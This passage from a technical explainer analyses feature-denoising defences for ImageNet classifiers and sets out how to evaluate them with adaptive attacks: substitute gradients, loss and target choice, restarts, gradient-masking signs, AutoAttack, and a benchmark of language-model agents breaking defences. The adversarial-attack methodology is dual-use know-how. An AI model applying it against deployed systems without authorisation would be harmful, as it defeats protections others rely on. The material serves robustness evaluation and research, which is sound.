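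yᵢ = (1/Z) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The function f measures similarity and Z normalises the sum. Xie and colleagues tested two versions of this filter and three simpler ones that use only a small neighbourhood, the 3×3 square around position i:

| Filter | Formula for yᵢ | Positions included |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means, Gaussian | f = exp( θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d ), Z = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) | All |
| Non-local means, dot product | f = xᵢᵀxⱼ, Z = N | All |
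| Bilateral | Either of the above, with the sum over neighbours only | 3×3 |
| Mean | Average of xⱼ | 3×3 |
| Median | Median of xⱼ, separately for each channel | 3×3 |

N is the number of positions and d the number of channels. In the Gaussian version, θ and φ are *embeddings*, learned linear maps that determine which features count as similar. The dot-product version worked well without embeddings, so the filter itself has no learned parameters. Because its weights need not add up to one, it can also change the overall size of the features.

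Dividing each exponential by their sum is the softmax formula. As Wang and colleagues point out, this makes the Gaussian version equivalent to *self-attention*, the central operation in transformer models, with θ producing the queries and φ the keys. Self-attention normally averages a third learned map, the values, but Xie and colleagues average the features themselves so that each channel still represents the same pattern after filtering.

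The softmax doesn't seem to matter much. Wang and colleagues found that a single block raised video classification accuracy from 71.8% to 72.7% with the softmax (the embedded Gaussian version) and to 72.9% without it (the dot product version). Xie and colleagues found the Gaussian version only marginally better against attacks.

### A dot-product example

Suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels. The first channel responds to the object and should be 1 everywhere. The second should be 0 everywhere, but an attacker has raised it to 0.8 at one position. Three positions hold (1, 0) and the fourth holds (1, 0.8), so the ratio of noise to signal at the fourth is 0.8.

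The fourth position has a dot product of 1 with each clean position and 1 + 0.8² = 1.64 with itself. Its filtered value is

¼ · [ 3 · (1, 0) + 1.64 · (1, 0.8) ] = (1.16, 0.328)

The ratio there has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.28. A clean position has a dot product of 1 with all four, so its filtered value is

¼ · [ 3 · (1, 0) + (1, 0.8) ] = (1, 0.2)

The ratio at the three clean positions has risen from 0 to 0.2. Averaged over the grid, the ratio is 0.20 before filtering and 0.22 afterwards, so the filter has mostly spread the noise around. Any benefit has to come from later layers that respond strongly to one large spurious value but hardly at all to several small ones.

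The skip connection then adds some of the noise back. If W leaves the filtered features unchanged, the block's output is (2.16, 1.128) at the attacked position, a ratio of 0.52, and (2, 0.2) at the others, a ratio of 0.10. A larger W moves these ratios closer to the filter's ratios of 0.28 and 0.20. W can also treat the channels differently, for example by subtracting the second one, but that would do damage on images where the second channel carries real information.

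The filter becomes less effective as the attacker changes more positions. These are the ratios after filtering, before the skip connection, when all four positions count as neighbours:

| Positions attacked | Dot product, attacked positions | Dot product, clean positions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
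| 4 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If all four positions hold (1, 0.8), none of the filters removes anything, and the dot-product version multiplies both the signal and the noise by 1.64.

Rearranging the formula shows why. The dot-product filter is the same as multiplying every xᵢ by one matrix:

yᵢ = M·xᵢ, where M = (1/N) · Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ

M measures how strongly each channel is active across the whole image, and how strongly each pair of channels is active together. Multiplying by M strengthens combinations of channels that are common in the image and weakens rare ones. The filter can therefore suppress rare noise, but it can't distinguish noise that appears throughout the image from signal.

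This is a serious limitation against an attacker who can coordinate changes. An L-infinity budget applies to each pixel separately, so altering the entire image uses no more of it than altering one corner. A white-box attacker can also take gradients through the filter to find changes that will survive it. The earlier layers determine whether any set of pixel changes can push the features the same way at every position, and training has to make that difficult.

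An attacker may not need to change many positions, because the dot product grows with the size of the features. If the fourth position held (3, 2.4), its noise-to-signal ratio would still be 0.8, but it would count three times as much in the average. The ratio at the clean positions would rise to 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a plain mean. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar weakness in an object detector that uses dot-product attention. A single adversarial patch drew the attention of every position to itself, and the detector missed the remaining objects. A patch attacker may change a small area as much as they like, which is a different threat from a small change to every pixel. However, a small limit on pixel changes does not directly limit the size of the features.

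The median does best in this example when only one position is noisy, yet non-local means did better in Xie's experiments. Perhaps the noise in real feature maps rarely affects only isolated positions.

### The training recipe

Xie and colleagues added four blocks to a ResNet-152, a standard network whose layers form four stages, placing one block at the end of each stage. Each stage works on a coarser grid than the one before, going from 56 by 56 positions in the first stage to 7 by 7 in the last for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

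The size of the grid matters because non-local means compares every position with every other, which takes about 9.8 million weights per image in the first stage and 2,401 in the last. The dot-product version can avoid most of this work by computing M first, which has 65,536 entries in the first stage. Facebook's code uses whichever order requires less computation. In a larger version with a block after every residual block (the small groups of layers that make up a stage), Xie and colleagues averaged over a coarser copy of the grid to make training feasible.

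The whole network, including the denoising blocks, was adversarially trained on ImageNet. For every batch, PGD took 30 steps of size 1 with a perturbation budget of ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget and most of the way back. Each attack targeted a specific wrong class. It started from a random point within the budget in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest.

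Training ran for 110 epochs on 128 GPUs, with 32 images per GPU and 4,096 per batch. A ResNet-152 without the blocks took about 52 hours to train. The attacks also passed through the blocks, so the network trained against perturbations already adapted to the current filters. This is probably the most important difference from Liao's denoiser.

### Removing parts of the block

To find out which parts of the block mattered, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the network. These are the accuracies under PGD with the Gaussian filter:

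| Block | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| Without the skip connection | Training failed | Training failed |

Without the convolution, the network did slightly worse under the 10-step attack than a ResNet-152 with no blocks, which reached 52.5% accuracy. Adding filtered features in a fixed proportion therefore doesn't help. Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising is not enough on its own and that the network has to learn how to combine the filtered features with the originals.

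The failure without the skip connection fits this explanation, since all the information would then have to pass through four filters. But training may have failed for a simpler reason. If the batch normalisation scale still started at zero, a block without a skip connection would output only zeros, and almost no gradient would reach the layers before it, whatever the filter did to the signal. Training again with a non-zero initial scale would distinguish the two explanations.

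### The null block as a control

Denoising blocks add weights, and a larger network might resist attacks better even without filtering. Xie and colleagues therefore tested a "null" block, which keeps the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but has no filter, so it returns xᵢ + W·xᵢ. It adds the same number of weights as a block with a mean, median or dot-product filter.

Every filter beat the null block under PGD with up to 100 steps. Every filter also beat deepening the network with four standard residual blocks. This is fairly good evidence that the filters do something that extra weights alone do not.

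The match is less exact for the Gaussian version, which gave the main results. The four convolutions add about 5.6 million weights, and in Facebook's code the embeddings add about another 5.6 million. The dot-product version is a cleaner comparison, and it performed almost as well, so the extra weights probably explain little of the gain.

But the null block doesn't control for everything that non-local means adds. It keeps each position separate, while non-local means lets every position influence every other. Such connections helped Wang and colleagues classify unattacked videos. The better results with local filters make it unlikely that long-range connections are the whole explanation. A stricter control would mix distant positions without averaging similar ones, for example with fixed random weights.

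### The blocks without adversarial training

Xie and colleagues also trained these networks on clean images only. The plain ResNet-152 reached 78.91% accuracy on clean test images, and two repeat runs differed from it by 0.05 points or less. The changes from adding blocks were also very small:

| Added to ResNet-152 | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Four standard residual blocks | +0.13 |
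| Four null blocks | +0.15 |
| Mean filter | +0.01 |
| Median filter | −0.12 |
| Bilateral filter, Gaussian | +0.15 |
| Non-local means, Gaussian | +0.17 |

None of these changes exceeds 0.2 points, and the null block did about as well as the best filter. Xie and colleagues say this matches their intuition, because feature noise appears only when someone attacks the network, so a filter should make no difference to clean images.

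In the adversarially trained networks, the blocks also raised accuracy on clean images from 62.32% to 65.30%, a gain nearly as large as the one under attack. Clean images contain no attack noise, so filtering it out can't be the only way the blocks help. Perhaps adversarial training is a harder task that strains the network's capacity, and the blocks make it easier to fit.

The experiment with ordinary training measured accuracy only on clean images, so it also cannot show whether the blocks protect a normally trained network. There is little reason to expect that they would. Ordinary training gives the network no attacked images from which to learn a useful W, and the bilateral pixel filter that Stalder and colleagues tested without adversarial training left accuracy under attack at 1.0%.

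## How to attack an architectural defence

Standard attacks can make a network with a new component look much more robust than it is, because the component may disrupt the gradients they follow. An evaluator therefore needs an *adaptive attack*, designed with full knowledge of the defence. A natural order is to specify the threat model, attack through the whole network, choose the loss and the target class, add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and then try attacks that use no gradients.

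### Fixing the threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they want. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives one for classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attacker controls the company that prints the ballots and wants the counting machine to read empty bubbles as votes. White-box access is realistic here because the latest US voluntary guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks.

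The attacker's goal also determines how much robust accuracy a defence needs. In one of Mahmood and colleagues' examples, a candidate is behind by two percentage points and 12% of voters leave the race blank. If the attacker alters every ballot and the machine has a robust accuracy of 90%, so that it misreads one altered bubble in ten, the trailing candidate wins by about half a point.

If a defence that claims white-box security uses randomness, the attacker should know how it makes random choices but not their outcomes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that limiting the attacker's computation, for example to a few thousand steps, is not meaningful. Making each attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

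### Attacking through the whole network

The attack's gradients should pass through every component, including any that seem harmless. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence whose last step computed log(exp(y)). This equals y, so the step had no effect on the prediction, but it made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the step was enough to break the defence.

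Most denoising filters are smooth, so an attacker can use ordinary gradients. Other components round numbers or jump between values, which leaves the gradient at zero or undefined. For example, *thermometer encoding* replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

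Athalye and colleagues get around this with a substitute gradient, a technique they call *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The attack runs the real component on the forward pass, so the loss is correct, but uses the gradient of a similar smooth function on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, the substitute replaces each jump with a ramp. For a component g that returns nearly the same image it receives, such as a pixel denoiser, the simplest substitute is the identity function:

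∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient, so the attack may need more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well as the backward pass works much worse, because the attack then targets a different network.

An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had made training less effective by weakening the attack that the network trained against. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later defences.

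Substitute gradients can also help to separate masked gradients from real resistance. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Hyperprior is a learned compressor that aims to stay close to the original pixels. CRDR has a high-realism setting that fills in plausible detail, such as invented leaf texture on a tree. These are the accuracies of an ImageNet classifier behind each compressor, with ten-step attacks at 4/255:

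| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| PGD against the classifier alone | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| PGD with the compressor's true gradients | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| Identity as the substitute | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| Trained network as the substitute | 1.0% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior's true gradients were useless to the attacker, but a good substitute made the defence collapse. For CRDR, the true gradients worked better than either substitute. An attack using gradients from another of CRDR's realism settings got only slightly further than the true gradients, to 34.5%. CRDR therefore largely withstood substitute gradients, although the attacks ran for only ten steps.

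### Choosing the loss

PGD normally increases the cross-entropy loss, the same loss used in training. This works badly when the network is very confident. With two classes, let m be the margin in raw scores (or *logits*) by which the true class leads. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is

−∇m / (1 + eᵐ)

The direction is right, since it reduces the lead, but the size shrinks exponentially as the lead grows:

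| Lead m | Factor multiplying the gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 36.6 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 97.8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ |

PGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient hinders the attack only if the computer rounds it to zero. The smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a logit lead of about 87.

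The last two rows come from a ballot classifier. Mahmood and colleagues compared two similar-looking marks that the network classified correctly. The gradient was nonzero for the mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, but exactly zero for the one with logits of 49.2 and −48.6. A zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, so taking more steps from there has no effect. Starting from a random point may help, but zero gradients were so common in these networks that they could still occur after the first step.

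The *logit-difference loss* avoids the exponential:

L = (highest logit of any wrong class) − (logit of the true class)

With two classes, this loss is −m, and its gradient is −∇m regardless of the network's confidence. The loss is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner introduced a targeted version in 2017, and evaluators often call this the C&W loss.

The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss divides the true class's lead over the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so the scale of the logits doesn't matter. Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, with the true class first. The DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 30 changes neither the predictions nor the adversarial examples, and the DLR loss is still −0.5. But the true class's lead grows from 4 to 120, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds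 to zero. The network then looks robust to ordinary PGD, which relies on that gradient, but is as vulnerable as before.

Such failures can be large. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences using 100-step PGD with several losses. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.1% accuracy under cross-entropy but 40.1% under the logit difference. The logit difference was the stronger loss on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, usually by one to three points, while cross-entropy was stronger by up to a point on the other three. The logit difference may sometimes be weaker because it ignores every class but two. Yu and colleagues use cross-entropy, which keeps all the classes, but first divide the logits by the gap between the top two. This came close to the best known result on most of the CIFAR-10 networks.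 The simplest precaution is to run several losses and keep the worst result for each image.

An attack can also use an unsuitable loss, and optimising that loss better may make the attack worse. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much. Its developers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. PGD pushes the network towards an extremely confident wrong answer, and the detector was good at detecting that abnormal confidence, so more steps would have made the attack easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the attacks, depending on its settings. Averaging the attack over the added noise reduced detection to zero.

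### Choosing the target

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. A *random-target* attack picks one wrong class at random and succeeds only if the network predicts that class. A *multi-targeted* attack targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

Suppose the true class's logit is 2 higher than class B's and 3 higher than class C's. Within the budget, an attacker can reduce the lead over B by at most 1.5 but the lead over C by 4. An untargeted attack with the logit-difference loss starts by targeting B, the closest rival, and may get stuck with B still 0.5 behind, because additional steps keep pushing towards B. A random-target attack picks C half the time. A multi-targeted attack tries both classes and finds the adversarial example.

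Random-target attacks become much weaker as the number of classes grows. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes. If an attacker can reach ten of them, a multi-targeted attack with a good optimiser always succeeds, while a random-target attack succeeds about 1% of the time. Accuracy under a random-target attack can therefore be far higher than accuracy against an attacker who accepts any error.

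Athalye and colleagues used random targets on ImageNet because many of its classes are closely related, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful failure. They also wanted to show that their attacks were strong, and causing a specified error is harder than causing any error. A defender has to show that the defence holds even against the easier goal, so Athalye and colleagues recommend untargeted attacks for testing defences. Xie and colleagues used random targets in their main tests of feature denoising, so re-tests with other targets are important.

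Trying every wrong class as a target takes nine times as much computation as trying one on CIFAR-10, and 999 times as much on ImageNet. When there are many classes, evaluators usually try only the wrong classes that the model scores highest.

### Adding steps and restarts

Once the loss and target are reasonable, the evaluator should increase the number of steps until accuracy levels off. Räber and colleagues did this for CRDR on 5,000 images, with true gradients and a budget of 4/255:

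| Steps | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% |
| 50 | 23.3% |
| 100 | 20.8% |
| 200 | 19.9% |
| 400 | 19.2% |

A ten-step test would have overstated the accuracy by almost a factor of two. The last doubling of the number of steps lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so this particular attack has nearly converged.

Räber and colleagues argue that the remaining accuracy is real and comes from realistic reconstruction. There is fairly good evidence that some of the resistance is real, since the same attack reduced accuracy to 1.3% at 16/255 and so was not stuck. But the loss varied about six times as much around an attacked image as it did for the classifier alone, which suggests that better attacks may exist. The defence also isn't impressive next to adversarial training. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with about the same clean accuracy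 kept 29.2% accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust public models, every model's accuracy fell.

Extra steps did not strengthen the attack on Hyperprior. Accuracy was 78.9% after 400 steps with its true gradients, and 79.2% when Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random noise as a control. This control is a useful test for any new component, because if an attack does no better than random directions, the gradients are not helping it.

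Restarts repeat the attack from different random starting points. According to Tramèr and colleagues, they can lower accuracy by ten points or more. An image should count as robust only if every run fails. If two attacks each leave 50% of images correctly classified, but only 30% are still correctly classified under both, the robust accuracy is at most 30%.

One randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had such noisy scores that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. To distinguish real adversarial examples from chance errors, Athalye and colleagues also report a stricter count for some randomised defences, in which an attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the image ten times out of ten. They compute the gradient for such defences by averaging over many random draws,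 a method called *expectation over transformation*.

### Attacks that use no gradients

*Score-based* attacks use only the network's output scores, and *decision-based* attacks use only its final answer. Both try many altered images and keep the changes that help. They are usually slower than gradient attacks, but a component that spoils the gradients doesn't stop them.

The clearest case is *k-winners-take-all*, an architectural defence designed to make gradients useless to an attacker. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss stays flat and then jumps. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training.

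Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated the average slope of the loss around each image, using 20,000 random perturbations per step for 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. This reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training would have achieved without the new component.

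The only black-box attacks in the original tests of k-winners-take-all were *transfer attacks*, which build a perturbation on another network and then try it on the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking isn't always deliberate, and the designer of a component may not know that it is happening. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

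- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

Two of the defences described above showed the second sign before anyone broke them. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. Attacking the bare classifier also hurt Hyperprior more than attacking through the compressor did.

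The unlimited-budget test is the easiest to interpret. At ε = 255/255, an attacker can set every pixel to any value and so turn a filled bubble into an empty one. A working attack must therefore reduce accuracy to zero. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 trained on ballot bubbles and ambiguous marks, using 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at exactly 16.6% for every budget from 4/255 to 255/255.

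A more elaborate version of PGD did even worse. With cross-entropy, it left the network with 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 and 64.4% at 255/255. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit difference, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. The network had no defence, but ordinary training on an easy task had made its predictions confident enough to mask its gradients.

Masking can also coexist with some real robustness. Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled and empty bubbles, kept 100% accuracy at 255/255 under every iterative cross-entropy attack, while a single-step attack reduced it to 0%. This is a clear case of masking, yet the network still had 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 when attacked with the logit-difference loss. Such warning signs show that a measurement is unreliable, but only a better attack can show how robust the network is.

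The absence of these signs proves little. Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case, and Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published tests of the noise-based detector they later defeated.

### What AutoAttack tests

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, packages much of this advice into a standard test. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

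| Attack | How it searches | Target |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with momentum and an automatic step size | Any wrong class |
| APGD with targeted DLR | The same search with a logit-based loss | Up to nine wrong classes in turn |
| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Up to nine wrong classes in turn |
| Square | Random square-shaped changes, using only the output scores | Any wrong class |

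AutoAttack protects against several of the mistakes above because it combines two kinds of loss, several targets and an attack that doesn't use gradients, and the evaluator has no step size to tune. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, one CIFAR-10 network kept at least 47% accuracy under 100-step PGD with every loss they tried, but only 39.8% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but they also mean that it doesn't adapt to the defence. Three of its four attacks need useful gradients, and the gradients through a component like Hyperprior would be mostly noise. The fourth, Square, normally stops after 5,000 queries per image, a tiny fraction of the number Tramèr and colleagues used against k-winners-take-all. The standard version doesn't average over a defence's random choices or try to evade a detector. Its targeted attacks try nine classes, which covers every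 wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. The DLR loss isn't defined for two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to drop its denominator.

AutoAttack is therefore a good minimum test. A defence that fails it is weaker than claimed, but one that passes may still fail against an attack aimed at its particular components. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all the defences they studied.

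### The record of published defences

Past results justify this suspicion. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen. The two defences they did not break were both forms of adversarial training.

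Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were then no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline. For twelve of the defences, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

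Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. They also don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. The record is so discouraging because the attacks used existing tools and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

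Such attacks also don't take long. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of an attack on another published defence. The attack took two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break, which the paper describes as typical.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this still holds by giving language-model agents a defence's description and code and asking them for adversarial images that defeat it. The best combination of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences and 37% of real ones.

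The 24 exercise-style defences come from a Google self-study course and use ideas from published defences, rewritten in short, clear code. The 51 real ones are research code, often messy and poorly documented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences. The newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. The gap between exercises and real defences suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working with the code.

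These figures describe models released by mid-2025, and later ones would probably do better. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark isn't conclusive evidence against the original defence. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that the defence works, because an expert might succeed where the agent didn't.

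While building the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. Anyone who wanted to test the accuracy published in the other 165 papers would first have to repair or rebuild the defence.

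## What feature denoising gains under each attack

Xie and colleagues' model with denoising blocks reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, which they compared with 27.9% for the best earlier defence. Their ResNet-152 reached 52.5% without the blocks, so the blocks account for 3.2 points of the nearly 28-point difference.

The earlier defence was adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a form of adversarial training that trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy. Its developers tested it on a different network, Inception-v3. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is between whole systems, and that other researchers had disputed ALP's robustness. They also attribute part of the improvement to their own implementation of adversarial training. Even their smaller ResNet-101 reached 49.7% without denoising blocks.

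Going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 added about 15 million weights and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The four Gaussian blocks added about 11 million weights and raised it by 3.2 points. By this rough measure, the blocks are a somewhat better use of extra weights than more depth.

The gain held up when the attack ran for longer. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 39.2% without the blocks and 42.6% with them, and it had fallen little over the last thousand steps. The test used all 50,000 validation images, so the *standard error* of the difference (the typical error due to the choice of test images) is only about 0.3 points. Retraining the same network could also change the result. Xie and colleagues repeated the ordinary training of their baseline and got almost identical accuracy, but they report no repeats of the adversarial training, which may well vary more. Still, a gain of about three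 points against this attack is probably real.

### How much of the gain is robustness

The blocks also raised accuracy on clean images, from 62.32% to 65.30%. A network that recognises more images before the attack will usually recognise more afterwards, even if it is no harder to fool. One way to separate the two effects is to divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy:

| Measure | Without blocks | With blocks |
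|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy after 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy after 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 62.9% | 65.2% |

If feature denoising had not changed the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps under attack, the higher clean accuracy would still have raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points after 10 steps and 1.9 points after 2,000. The remaining 0.7 and 1.5 points of the gain come from greater resistance to the attack.

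This calculation probably understates the resistance, because it assumes that the extra images the network learned to recognise are as hard to attack as the rest. Many of them are probably borderline cases that an attacker can easily push back over the decision boundary. A user who cares about accuracy under attack benefits from the full three points wherever they come from. Adversarial training usually forces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, so a component that improves both is useful.

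### Attacks built on other networks

Xie and colleagues also tested their networks against black-box attacks, using the five best attack programs from a 2017 competition with a budget of 32/255, twice that used in training. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly, a rule they call "all-or-nothing".

| Network | Accuracy against all five attacks |
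|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, no blocks | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four blocks using local filters | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With four dot-product blocks | 46.2% |
| With four Gaussian blocks | 46.4% |
| With Gaussian blocks throughout | 49.5% |

The four Gaussian blocks gained 3.3 points over the plain network, but null blocks, which contain no filter, gained 1.0 point. The fairest test of the filter is to compare the null blocks with the dot-product blocks, because both add the same number of weights. The dot-product blocks gained 2.1 points more.

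The mean, median and bilateral filters did no better than the null block here, although all three had beaten it under white-box PGD. Xie and colleagues conclude that non-local filtering matters more than local filtering against these attacks. This casts doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from denoising itself, since mean and median filters also remove noise. Non-local filters also connect distant parts of the image, and that connection may account for much of the benefit.

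The highest figure, 49.5%, comes from a much larger network, which has one denoising block for each of ResNet-152's 50 residual blocks instead of four in total. The 1×1 convolutions in these blocks add about 53 million weights, which nearly doubles the size of the network, and the embeddings in the Gaussian filter add roughly as many again. Xie and colleagues report no null version of this size, so it's unclear how much of the additional 3.1 points comes from filtering.

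These black-box attacks were also fairly weak. The plain network kept 43.1% accuracy at 32/255 against the five attackers, who couldn't see its weights. It kept only 39.2% against 2,000 steps of white-box PGD, which uses the weights, even though that attack had half the budget.

### The 2018 competition

Feature denoising's first place in the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses looks like the strongest evidence for it. Each defence faced 48 attackers unknown to its designers, on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. The budget was again 32/255, and the all-or-nothing rule applied. The entry based on denoising blocks had 50.6% accuracy and the runner-up had 40.8%. Every other team was below 10%, and many were below 1%.

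The result shows that the whole system resisted attacks designed without access to it well. It doesn't show how much the denoising blocks contributed, because nobody entered the same network without them. The winning entry used a different backbone from the main experiments, ResNeXt-101, with a denoising block after every residual block and slightly different training settings. Its ten-point lead could come from the backbone, the adversarial training, the blocks or some weakness in the runner-up. The five-attack test does have a matched baseline, the plain ResNet-152, which already scored 43.1%.

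A good competition result is also weak evidence of white-box robustness. Xie and colleagues tested the winning entry with white-box PGD and found 56.0% accuracy after 10 steps and 40.4% after 100. The ResNet-152 with only four blocks had 55.7% and 45.5%, so the winner was five points worse under the longer attack. The previous year's winner, the pixel denoiser by Liao and colleagues, scored 0.04% in the five-attack test and only 13.4% when the two most damaging attacks were excluded.

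### Attacks without a fixed target

All the white-box results so far come from attacks that pushed each image towards one wrong class, chosen at random from 999. Xie and colleagues counted any misclassification as a failure, even if the network predicted a class other than the target. But the attacks were optimised to produce the target class rather than whichever error was easiest to cause, and the networks had been trained against targeted attacks of the same kind.

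Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked the published networks without a fixed target. Their attack used the logit-difference loss and could switch to a different wrong class as it ran. It took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. It used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, which they had found made the attack stronger than moving every pixel by the same amount.

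They also trained and tested their own versions of both networks at a smaller budget, 4/255. The last column below gives the success rate of a separate random-target attack.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, no fixed target | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Without blocks | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4/255 | Without blocks | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
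| 4/255 | With blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

The low accuracies at 16/255 are the most important result. The network with denoising blocks kept only 7.5% accuracy, compared with 42.6% under 2,000 steps of PGD. Qin and colleagues chose targets differently, but they also used a different loss and optimiser, more restarts and fewer images. The last column still suggests that the target matters a great deal. At 4/255, the attacker almost never made the networks predict a randomly chosen class, but could make them misclassify more than 40% of the images they had previously classified correctly.

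The comparison between the networks is much less clear, because Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images to save computation. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

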